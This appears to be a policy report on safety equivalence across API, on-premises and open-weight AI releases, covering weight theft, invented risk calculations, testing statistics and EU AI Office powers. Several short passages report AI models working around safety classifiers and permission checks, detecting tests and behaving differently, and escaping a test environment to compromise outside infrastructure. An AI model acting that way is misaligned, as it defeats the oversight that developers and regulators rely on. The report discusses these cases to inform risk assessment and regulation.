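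Mistral AI, the French developer, has fairly strong inspection rights when its models run on customers' infrastructure. Its terms (Mistral AI, 2026) allow one audit a year at ten business days' notice, with access to premises and computer systems. Customers must immediately report any suspected leak of the weights, and Mistral can order them to destroy unauthorised copies. Customers with usage limits must also submit quarterly reports, but these record usage in billing units such as seats or pages and do not cover misuse.

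Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which bans uses such as weapons development and fraud, doesn't apply to products on a customer's infrastructure, where Mistral can see less of how they are used. The terms still apply the policy to audio products, but for other models an auditor would have to look for a ban elsewhere in the contract. On its own platform, Mistral may monitor use automatically under the policy (Mistral AI's *Additional Terms*).

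Google's terms for isolated sites mainly protect the model. Customers must restrict access to staff who need it, keep access logs, secure the rooms that contain the hardware and report breaches promptly. Google can suspend a customer that fails to do this, and the customer must delete the models when the contract ends. If a customer turns off safety filters where a service permits it, the customer alone is responsible for the output, which assigns liability for harm but doesn't make harm less likely.

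Cohere leaves most monitoring to its customers. In its safety framework, Cohere (2025) commits to monitoring for abuse and closing accounts where it can see usage directly, and to making sure customers with private deployments understand that they are responsible for monitoring. It considers malicious uses such as writing malware unlikely in businesses because of the controls businesses typically have. This is plausible, but Cohere gives no data to support it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to prevent misuse after deployment in all 12 company policies except Cohere's.

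Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from its previous models. This standard has the same weakness as other moving baselines. A new model could refuse as often as the last one and still be more dangerous, because it is more capable when it doesn't refuse.

These documents set out duties, but they don't report how often customers carry them out. A supplier that wanted to prove its arrangements worked could collect four kinds of evidence:

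- **Planted requests.** Testers send harmful requests from ordinary staff accounts, with senior management's consent, and record how many the filter blocks and how long the customer takes to notice the rest.
- **Configuration checks.** Signed reports from each site confirm which version is running and whether its filters are on.
- **Revocation drills.** The supplier orders a site to stop or delete the model and times the response.
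- **Random audits.** The supplier inspects a random sample of customers and publishes the number of breaches.

A supplier has to audit a fairly large sample of its customers. If 5% of its many customers have switched off their filters, 20 random audits have a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and about 60 audits have a 95% chance. Ten days' notice would give a dishonest customer time to switch the filters back on, so signed configuration reports would be better evidence than scheduled visits.

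Customers also have to watch for misbehaviour by the model itself. During Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A provider that sees all its traffic can spot a pattern that rare, but a single hospital or bank probably can't. Contracts should require customers to report such incidents to the supplier, which can combine reports from different customers.

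Cohere, Mistral and Google have described their controls for on-premises models, but there is little public evidence of how often people misuse models at private sites, how quickly customers detect misuse or how many customers remove safeguards. Outside certification fills only part of this gap. Google's isolated product has a provisional authorisation from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*), which is good evidence that it can protect sensitive data but does not show whether the model would help an authorised user cause harm. Until suppliers publish tests from real sites, they should treat the customer's monitoring as unproven and leave a wider safety margin.

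### Weight theft as an unplanned open release

All these controls depend on keeping the weights private. If someone steals and publishes the weights, an API or on-premises model becomes an open-weight model that its developer never assessed for open release.

Someone who stole the weights of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would get the model's abilities without any filters and could increase them by fine-tuning. With its filters on, the model performs like the weaker Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but with the cyber safeguards off, the same weights produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, tested without the browser's other defences. Anthropic also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

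The risk of theft grows with the number of sites that hold a copy of the weights. If each site has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, a supplier with 50 customer sites has a nearly 40% chance of at least one theft that year. Confidential computing is valuable mainly because it can lower the risk at each site. The EU Code's security objectives still apply to copies at customer sites.

Even a small chance of theft can outweigh the benefit of careful vetting. If q is the probability that the weights become public, the expected exposure is

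(1 − q) × s₁ + q × s₂

where s₁ is the exposure factor for the planned release and s₂ is the factor for open weights. In the figures from Anterola and colleagues, s₂ is 2 and vetting brings s₁ down to about 0.005. With a 1% chance of publication, expected exposure rises to about 0.025, five times what it would be without theft. These rough factors cover vetted APIs rather than on-premises sites, and a thief such as a foreign government might keep the weights secret. But the calculation suggests that a supplier with well-vetted customers should worry more about losing the weights than about those customers' requests.

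A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing the weights. Anthropic treats this as a safety risk because the rival can release the resulting model without adequate safeguards. Contracts can forbid distillation, as Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* do for model extraction, but a supplier that can't see a customer's traffic would have difficulty detecting it.

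Developers of closed models should run the worst-case fine-tuning tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b, even if they never plan to publish the weights, because the weights could be stolen. Testing with the filters off shows the capabilities a thief would have immediately, but not those the thief could add by fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model would be too dangerous to release openly, the developer's safety claim depends on keeping the weights secure, and the developer must support that claim with evidence from every site that holds them.

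## Applying one risk limit to three release methods

Filters, weight theft and gaps in a model's knowledge all affect how dangerous a release is, but developers measure them in different units. To apply one limit to an API, an on-premises model and open weights, a regulator must convert these measurements into the same quantity. The example below does so with invented numbers.

### An invented example

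Suppose a regulator limits each release to 0.01 added serious events a year, or one per century on average. Suppose also that people try to misuse the model 1,000 times a year, and that an attempt that gets the model's full help has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious event that would not otherwise happen. Without safeguards, the model would add 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 events a year, ten times the limit.

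If the weights are private, the added risk is

R = 0.1 × [(1 − q) × a + q]

where a is the share of attempts that get the model's help and q is the yearly chance that someone steals and publishes the weights. For the API, this gives 0.1 × (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.00595. For open weights, the added risk is 0.1 times the share of dangerous help that remains after the developer has filtered the training data.

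| Model | Attempts that get help | Yearly chance of theft | Help that remains | Added events a year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 5% | 1% | 100% | 0.006 | Yes |
| On-premises | 2% | 5% | 100% | 0.007 | Yes |
| Open-weight, removable safeguards only | 100% | Not applicable | 100% | 0.1 | No |
| Open-weight, strong data filtering | 100% | Not applicable | 5% | 0.005 | Yes |
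| Open-weight, weaker data filtering | 100% | Not applicable | 20% | 0.02 | No |

Three of the five releases meet the limit, one for each release method. The on-premises supplier keeps out more attackers than the API provider does, but its weights are stored at more sites. Theft accounts for almost three-quarters of its risk, compared with about a sixth for the API. The open-weight developer can't exclude anyone, so meeting the limit depends on how much dangerous help remains after attackers have tried to restore it by fine-tuning, and removing 80% of that help isn't enough.

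The calculation makes a large simplification by assuming that a theft exposes the model for the whole year. If thefts happened at random times, stolen weights would circulate for half of the first year on average. The API's risk would then be 0.0055 and the on-premises model's 0.0045, so the on-premises model would be the safer of the two. Their order in the table therefore depends on this assumption and doesn't show which release method is safer.

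### Which inputs change the verdict

Each figure in the next table is the value at which one input would bring a release to the limit if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Model | Attempts that get help | Yearly chance of theft | Help that remains | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 9.1% | 5.3% | Not tested | 1,680 |
| On-premises | 5.3% | 8.2% | Not tested | 1,450 |
| Open-weight, strong data filtering | Already 100% | Not applicable | 10% | 2,000 |

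None of these releases has much room for error. The API would exceed the risk limit if its filters missed about twice as many attempts as the provider thought, and the filtered open-weight model would exceed it if attackers could restore a tenth of the dangerous help.

The inputs that all the releases share matter even more. If the chance of success with full help were 1 in 100,000, even the open-weight model with removable safeguards would only just reach the limit, while at 1 in 1,000 every release in the example would fail. A tenfold error in this estimate can therefore affect the result more than the choice of release method.

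Uncertainty about this value also raises the average risk. Suppose the regulator considers 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely. The example uses the middle value, but the average is 3.7 in 10,000 because the highest value accounts for most of it. The API's expected risk then becomes 0.022, more than twice the limit. A regulator therefore has to specify whether its limit applies to the average or to the middle estimate.

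Inputs can also rise together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A more capable AI model might attract more attackers, give each a better chance of success and lead more people to try to steal it. If all three inputs rose by half, the API's risk would increase to about 0.014, which exceeds the limit, although none of these increases would exceed it alone.

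An equivalence claim is easier to support than a claim about absolute risk, because a comparison between two releases is less sensitive to the inputs they share. If both attract the same number of attempts, the filtered open-weight model has 16% less risk than the API, whatever the chance of success. But if the open-weight model attracted 20% more attempts, perhaps because attackers preferred a model that nobody monitors, it would be riskier than the API.

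### Yearly and lifetime limits

Unlike a yearly limit, a lifetime limit accounts for how many years the risk lasts. It is strict on API and on-premises developers as well as open-weight ones, because their weights can be stolen, and stolen weights stay in circulation just as published ones do.

Suppose the API and on-premises models are in service for two years, and their developers then delete every copy they control. People keep using open or stolen weights until ten years after the first release, and the other inputs stay constant.

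| Model | Added events a year in service | Added events over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| API | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| On-premises | 0.007 | 0.096 |
| Open-weight, strong data filtering | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The on-premises model now has the highest risk. If a thief publishes its weights, attackers will have an unfiltered model for up to ten years, whereas the open-weight model never had most of the dangerous knowledge. A lifetime limit of 0.06 would rule out the on-premises model and allow the other two.

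These totals could be much too high, because the model adds less risk once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* represents this with an exponential curve. If a release adds r events a year at first and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the total over T years is

r × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

In the paper's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, so λ is 0.95. The filtered open-weight model would then add about 0.005 events over ten years, roughly the same as in its first year. For opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes, λ could be close to zero and the total would stay near 0.05. A regulator therefore needs to know who the likely attackers are before it sets a sensible lifetime limit. If it measures risk against a fixed date instead of current models, it shouldn't reduce the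 total to account for substitutes.

The totals could also be too low. If better fine-tuning methods reduced the filter's effect from 95% to 80% after three years, the open-weight model would add 0.02 events in each later year and a total of 0.155 over ten years. It would meet the yearly limit at release but exceed it in the fourth year.

An API provider doesn't need to predict so far ahead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structured argument that an API's safeguards keep risk below a threshold. The developer keeps testing after release and acts before its risk estimate crosses the threshold, so its cautious forecast only has to cover the time a correction would take. The paper uses one month as a stand-in for that time.

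In the invented example, even a month could be too long. If the API's filters failed completely for a month, its risk for the year would be about 0.014. It would exceed the limit after about 16 days of complete failure. The provider's ability to fix its model justifies a shorter forecast only if it can fix the model that quickly.

A regulator could reasonably use both limits. The yearly limit should apply in every year that people can still use copies of the model, so an open-weight developer would have to account for attacks improving over time. The lifetime limit would cap the total harm from a release that stays just below the yearly limit for many years.

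### Why finding no difference does not prove equivalence

A test that finds no statistically significant difference between two models, or between two sets of safeguards, may have been too small to detect one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models with their safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

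The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from AI cutting success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, although the interval still included no effect. A developer that cited the main result as proof of "no uplift" would be claiming far more than the evidence supports. The trial also predates the much stronger models of 2026.

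Medical researchers have a better method for this kind of question, the non-inferiority trial. They set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest loss of performance they would accept. They assume that the new treatment is worse by at least that much until the data rule it out. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, expects the whole 95% confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. A small, noisy trial produces a wide interval, which makes it harder for the company to show non-inferiority.

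The same method would work for AI safeguards. Suppose the API provider in the example wants to replace its filter, which lets through 5% of attempts. The API would reach the risk limit if the filter let through 9.1%, so the new filter's rate could be at most about four percentage points higher than the old one's. A cautious regulator might set the margin at two points.

The provider tests both filters on 200 attempts each, and each lets through ten. The observed rates are identical, but the confidence interval for the difference extends about 4.3 percentage points either way, so the new filter hasn't passed. If the provider tests each filter on 1,000 attempts and each lets through 50, the interval narrows to about 1.9 points either way and the new filter passes.

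EMA gives no universal rule for choosing a margin and requires researchers to justify theirs on clinical and statistical grounds. An AI regulator, by contrast, can derive the margin from the risk limit. It should also compare every new filter with the original, so that small losses don't accumulate.

### What 59 tests without a failure can prove

A developer may want to show that its safeguards fail less than 5% of the time, without comparing them to anything else. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at 59 trials, where it is 4.8%. The developer therefore needs 59 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

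Engineers use the same reasoning to test electronic components (Electronics Cooling, 2025), and it also applies to accident records. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) begins with a public dispute over Canadian gas pipeline joints. One side called the joints' safety "absolute" because nobody had reported an incident, and the other replied that the risk could be very small but never zero.

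A safeguard needs a true failure rate well below 5% to pass reliably. A filter with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. If the developer allows one failure, it needs 93 trials to support the same claim. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

This method cannot establish the most important number in the example, the probability that an attempt with full help causes a serious event. To show directly that this probability is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic attempts without an event, which nobody could run safely.

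The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and adaptive attackers violate that assumption. If testers write 59 versions of one jailbreak and the filter detects the technique they share, the testers learn little more than they would from one trial. A real attacker would try a different technique, guided by what the filter blocked. Successes are not independent either, because an attacker who finds a working method can reuse and share it.

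For example, one filter might let through a random 5% of attempts every year. Another might block every attempt until someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and then let every attempt through. If the chance of that happening is 5% in any year, both filters add 0.005 events a year on average, leaving theft aside. But the second filter could pass thousands of tests in a year when nobody has found the jailbreak, and still add 0.1 events in a year when someone has.

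Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring effort. Testers try to get as many harmful requests answered as they can, in any order and by any method, and the developer records how many they get answered and how long they spend. The developer also adds time for each account ban, based on how long a separate team needs to get a new account, and compares the result with how long attackers would be willing to persist. The testers have to be more skilled than the expected attackers, or the developer will overestimate the effort required. The estimate can also become out of date as more people look for weaknesses.

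### How published risk models compare

Published models use the same basic method as the invented example, though they usually also multiply by the harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. In its main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) made their own estimates.

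Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey of 46 experts about any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In the scenario below, AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

| Estimate | Yearly chance without the AI ability | Yearly chance with it | Added events a year |
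|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.009 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.005 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, no new safeguards | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.0095 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.001 |

All four middle estimates would fall within the invented limit of 0.01, three of them without any safeguards. But a model that met this limit wouldn't necessarily be safe to release. Righetti's estimate corresponds to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, so 0.01 would be a very lenient limit for epidemics. A regulator setting a limit on the number of events has to consider how severe each one would be.

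The safeguards in the last row remove almost 90% of the added risk, but they combine closed weights and jailbreak protection with a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The survey result doesn't separate the effects of these measures. The distinction matters for a common standard because screening would also stop some attackers who used an open-weight model.

The uncertainty in these estimates is much larger than the differences between them. Righetti's 90% range for the chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its upper end is far above the invented limit. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. In the same forecasters' earlier predictions for the trial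 by Hong and colleagues, the median success rate for the group with AI was 27%, about five times the actual rate, and the virologists were the least accurate.

Cyber risk models have more past attacks to draw on, but they have the same problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* combines estimates through Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws plausible values for each input and calculates the resulting risk. For ransomware against small companies, human experts estimated increases in risk that were sometimes ten or more times as large as those estimated by language models simulating experts. The other eight scenarios used only the language models' estimates. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

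The closest published counterpart to the invented example is the cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues, which uses a reference point of $1 billion a year. They estimate $136 billion for open weights, $68 billion for a public API, $39 billion for an API with safety filters and $0.3 billion for an API restricted to vetted customers. Under these assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public API's level to meet the reference point. Their filters fall far short of that, whereas the invented API stops 95% of attempts.

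The verdict on the public API is much firmer than the one on the vetted API. Anterola and colleagues tested their results against a tenfold range for the total cost of cybercrime, and the estimated harm from the public API stayed above $1 billion throughout. It also stayed far above that level when they assumed that defenders' use of AI cancelled all the extra harm from low-skill attacks. The estimate for the vetted API reached $0.63 billion at the top of the range, where the vetted API could fail if vetting worked only half as well as they guessed. A regulator could act on the public API verdict with some confidence, but it should ask for measurements of how well vetting works before relying on the other.

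## How a reviewer should test an equivalence claim

A regulator that wants to know how well a provider vets its customers, or how much a filtered model still knows, will usually get the figures from the developer. The developer also chooses most of the assumptions in its equivalence claim, so someone independent has to check them. The review should have five steps, in this order:

1. Fix the outcome and the baseline.
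2. Test the weakest assumption.
3. Check the safety margin.
4. Name the conditions that would void the approval.
5. Decide who monitors those conditions.

Aviation and rail authorities already have procedures for claims like these, and most of the steps come from them.

### How aviation and rail authorities accept alternatives

US aviation law lets a manufacturer depart from a design rule if compensating factors "provide an equivalent level of safety" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The manufacturer can't decide this alone, because the statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, also requires the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to agree.

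The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) sets out the process. The manufacturer makes the request and supplies the data. FAA staff record both sides' positions, then write a memorandum that has to cover:

- why the manufacturer needs the finding
- which rules apply
- which features of the design make the finding necessary
- which design changes, limits or equipment compensate for them
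- how these provide the level of safety that the rule intended
- what the local certification office recommends

A more senior office has to approve the memorandum before the FAA certifies the design. The FAA then publishes it, so other manufacturers can see the reasoning. The memorandum also records what the manufacturer has to maintain for the aircraft to stay airworthy.

An AI developer could use the same headings. Suppose an open-weight developer can't monitor prompts and offers training-data filtering instead. It would have to say which harms the monitoring rule is meant to prevent and show that filtering prevents them equally well. If the rule is meant to catch both weapons development and fraud, removing virology from the training data would not prevent the fraud.

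Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), an EU railway company making a significant change can show that a risk is acceptable in any of three ways.

| Method | What the company shows | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It follows widely recognised rules that are relevant to the hazard | The default security measures in the EU Code |
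| Reference system | Its system is as safe as a similar one that has proved acceptable in use | A safe reference model |
| Explicit risk estimate | The estimated risk meets criteria based on EU or national rules | A calculation against a numerical risk limit |

An independent assessor checks the work but may not impose a method. A company that departs from a code of practice has to show that its alternative is at least as safe.

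A rail reference system must still qualify for approval today. The EU Code is more lenient, since any AI model released before July 2025 meets its first condition for a safe reference model. A rail reference system must also operate under conditions similar to the new system's. A model behind an API would fail that test as the reference for a model with published weights.

AI developers would struggle to meet the rail requirements for explicit estimates, under which small changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. In the invented example, the API exceeded the risk limit if attempts at misuse were 68% higher than assumed, which is a small error when nobody can count the attempts. A reviewer should therefore be reluctant to accept a claim that depends on an explicit estimate alone.

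The rail regulation does set some numerical targets. If a technical failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. But the company must also use recognised quality processes to control systematic failures, which recur under a particular combination of inputs. A jailbreak is a systematic failure, so a reviewer should examine how the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks, as well as how many tests its filter passed.

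The comparison with transport has limits. Attackers may study an AI model's safety case to find its weak point, a risk that doesn't arise with weather or metal fatigue. A new AI model also has no service records, while rail engineers can draw on years of them.

### Leaky homes in New Zealand and Volkswagen's emissions tests

New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. The code required outside walls to keep out water that could damage the building. Builders could meet this requirement by following published solutions or by asking a local council or private certifier to accept an alternative.

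Many builders then fixed flat, plaster-like cladding directly to the frame of the house, which left no gap for water to drain. During the same decade, the accepted standards began to allow frames of untreated pine, which rots if it stays damp. In 2009, consultants to the government estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of about NZ$11 billion.

The outcome the code required was sensible, but an inspector could not see at approval whether a wall would leak years later. Private certifiers also depended on the building industry for their business. The two changes were much worse together than apart, because builders lost the safety margin that treated timber had provided just as leaks became more likely.

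AI developers could make the same mistake. A provider might relax its filters because its model refuses dangerous requests reliably, and later relax the refusal training because the filters work well. The rail regulation addresses this by requiring companies that assess a new change to also count recent changes they had judged insignificant.

Volkswagen evaded a standard that was much easier to measure. Software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company had fitted the software to about 11 million cars worldwide by the time US regulators exposed it in 2015.

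The limit was clear, but the scheme worked because regulators relied on a laboratory test that every manufacturer knew in advance. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

An API provider could recognise a tester's account and apply stricter filters to it. An open-weight developer can't do this once testers have their own copy of the weights. However, a model may detect a test and respond more cautiously, whatever its release method. Reviewers should keep some tests secret and include some that look like ordinary use.

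### Applying the five steps

The invented example of the filtered open-weight model shows how a review would work. If attackers can get 5% of the dangerous help an unfiltered model would give, the filtered model adds 0.005 serious events a year, which is below the limit of 0.01.

The reviewer first writes down the limit, the harms it covers, the period and the dated baseline. This must happen before anyone sees the developer's results, or the developer could choose the comparison that makes its model look best.

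The weakest assumption is the one most likely to be wrong by enough to reverse the verdict. In this example, the release would reach the limit if either the number of attempts or the share of remaining help doubled. A reviewer can't count attempts on private machines, but an outside team can try to restore the missing knowledge. The reviewer should therefore spend most of the testing budget on trying to restore it, and allow a margin for error in the estimated number of attempts.

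Suppose the outside team raises the remaining help from 5% to 7%. The estimated risk is then 0.007, still below the limit. But if there were also 50% more attempts than expected, the risk would be 0.0105 and the release would fail. Before the test, the reviewer should decide how large a margin to require, because a developer can always argue afterwards that a small one is enough.

Approval should lapse before the risk reaches the limit, to leave time to act. The table uses a trigger of 80% of the limit, or 0.008 events a year, with the other inputs held constant.

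| Release | Assumption to test | How to test it | Approval lapses if | Who monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Filters let through 5% of attempts | Outsiders attack the live service from ordinary accounts | They let through more than 7.1% | Provider, with unannounced outside tests |
| On-premises | The yearly chance of theft is 5% | Outsiders try to steal the weights from a sample of sites | The estimated chance exceeds 6.1%, or a theft happens | Customers and supplier, with outside inspections |
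| Open-weight | 5% of the dangerous help remains | Outsiders fine-tune the model with their own data | Anyone restores more than 8% | Developer and outside laboratories |

A real approval would need several conditions. For example, the API's approval should lapse if someone steals the model's weights, and the on-premises supplier's approval should lapse if customers switch off their filters. "A significant change in risk" would be a poor condition because the developer could dispute whether it had happened.

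### The AI Office's powers and staff

In the EU, the main reviewer is the AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Three articles of the AI Act give it most of the powers it needs to test an equivalence claim.

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

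If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. The article also lets the European Commission appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other means.

Article 93 lets the Commission require corrective measures. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A provider that breaks the rules also risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

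*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) considerably strengthens the testing power. The European Commission can request the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the tests. This would make it harder for a provider to do what Volkswagen did, although a provider that knows an evaluation is under way could still prepare for it.

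These powers suit API models best, because the AI Office can test the live service, order a fix and test again. For an on-premises model, it can demand the supplier's weights and records. But the rules are addressed to the provider, so it is less clear how far the AI Office could inspect a customer's building. The supplier's contracts with customers should therefore also give regulators access.

For open weights, the main weakness is timing. The FAA has to accept an equivalence claim before it certifies an aircraft, but an AI developer in the EU doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. The AI Office may not receive the Model Report until the weights are public.

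The Commission can block a release in an emergency, even before it opens formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the law. To find such evidence in time, the AI Office should start when a developer gives notice of a systemic-risk model whose weights it plans to publish. The Office should use the months before release to ask for the developer's equivalence claim and run the most important tests.

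Staffing will limit how many of these reviews the AI Office can do. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Until then, the office will have to concentrate on a few developers and rely on outsiders for much of the testing.

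### When two tests are equally effective

EU law also limits how much testing the AI Office can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how the principle of proportionality applies. Both lead authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. A required test must be suitable, meaning it provides enough information about the risk, and necessary, meaning no less burdensome test is equally effective. Its burden also must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

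A developer could challenge an expensive test by offering a cheaper one that is equally effective. But researchers have no settled method for deciding whether two tests are equally effective. Mougan and colleagues would judge a test by how realistic it is, how well it detects changes in ability, how closely it relates to the risk and how rigorous it is. One test may be better on some criteria and worse on others, so the regulator still has to decide which differences matter.

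They compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws:

| Test | What it involves | Burden | What the result tells a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model sees the sections of code that contain the flaws | Low | Failure suggests low risk; success shows little |
| BountyBench | The model does a wider range of tasks, under conditions closer to those of human experts | Higher, with several systems to set up | Where in an attack the model fails |
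| CyberGym | The model works on a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest | More reliable evidence of realistic ability |

A regulator could start with the least demanding test and require a harder one only if the model does well. This is a sensible way to clear weak models quickly, but it would save little work on the strongest. GLM-5.3 already does well on CyberGym, so a regulator would learn almost nothing new about the model from a test that points out the flawed code.

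Mougan and colleagues suggest that regulators could use open availability as an early indicator of risk when choosing a test. They would also weigh the test's burden against the provider's size, its release strategy and how far its constraints result from its own choices. On this reasoning, a large developer that plans to publish weights has little ground to object to a long test before release, because it chose a release method that prevents it from correcting the model later.

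Until researchers agree on a method, a reviewer can run both tests on the same models, including one that the reviewer has fine-tuned to be dangerous. If that model passes the cheaper test, the two tests are not equally effective. A reviewer can compare safeguards the same way, because one filter may stop more amateurs than another but fewer experts.

### What outside auditors could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about its current limits.

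They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely more on information from the company than at higher levels. They recommend this level for advanced AI in general, but want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, with more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit today would therefore not reliably catch a company that cheated as Volkswagen did.

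Every audit finding used to support an equivalence claim should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. For an API model, automated checks could detect some failed assumptions within hours. A finding about published weights can lapse when someone invents a better fine-tuning method.

Auditors also have to be independent, as New Zealand's experience with private certifiers suggests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies. When the Commission appoints its own experts, it considers their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission applied this criterion strictly, it could exclude many of the most experienced testers, because AI companies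 are often their clients. The Commission would do better to bar experts from reviewing their own recent clients and to pay the experts itself.

Companies largely decide which outsiders get access to a model before release. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to hosting outside evaluators. If reviewers need a company's permission, they can't insist on testing the assumption that concerns them most.

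### Who watches an open-weight model after release

The rail regulation contains a useful principle for monitoring. A company may give another party only safety duties within its control. If the company can't carry out a measure itself, it can transfer responsibility for the hazard only to someone who agrees to take it.

An open-weight developer can transfer some monitoring to companies that host the model online, but nobody can take responsibility for monitoring copies that strangers run on their own computers. The reviewer should reject an equivalence claim that depends on monitoring those copies.

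Other parts of the claim are easier to monitor, because anyone with the weights can keep testing them. A reasonable plan would divide the work as follows:

- The developer retests the published weights at fixed intervals, using the latest fine-tuning methods and software tools.
- Independent laboratories try to restore the missing knowledge and report how much it cost them.
- Hosting companies report misuse and the spread of versions without safeguards.
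- The AI Office compares these findings with incident reports and decides whether the approval has lapsed.

People may still be using the model after its developer goes out of business. The approval should therefore name a second organisation to take over the testing, and the developer should set aside money for that testing before release.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may reveal a developer that hid its test results, but are less likely to reveal an attacker who works alone.

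Incident reports have gaps even for closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. OpenAI could establish what had happened because it was running the models itself, but the developer of a downloaded model often can't.

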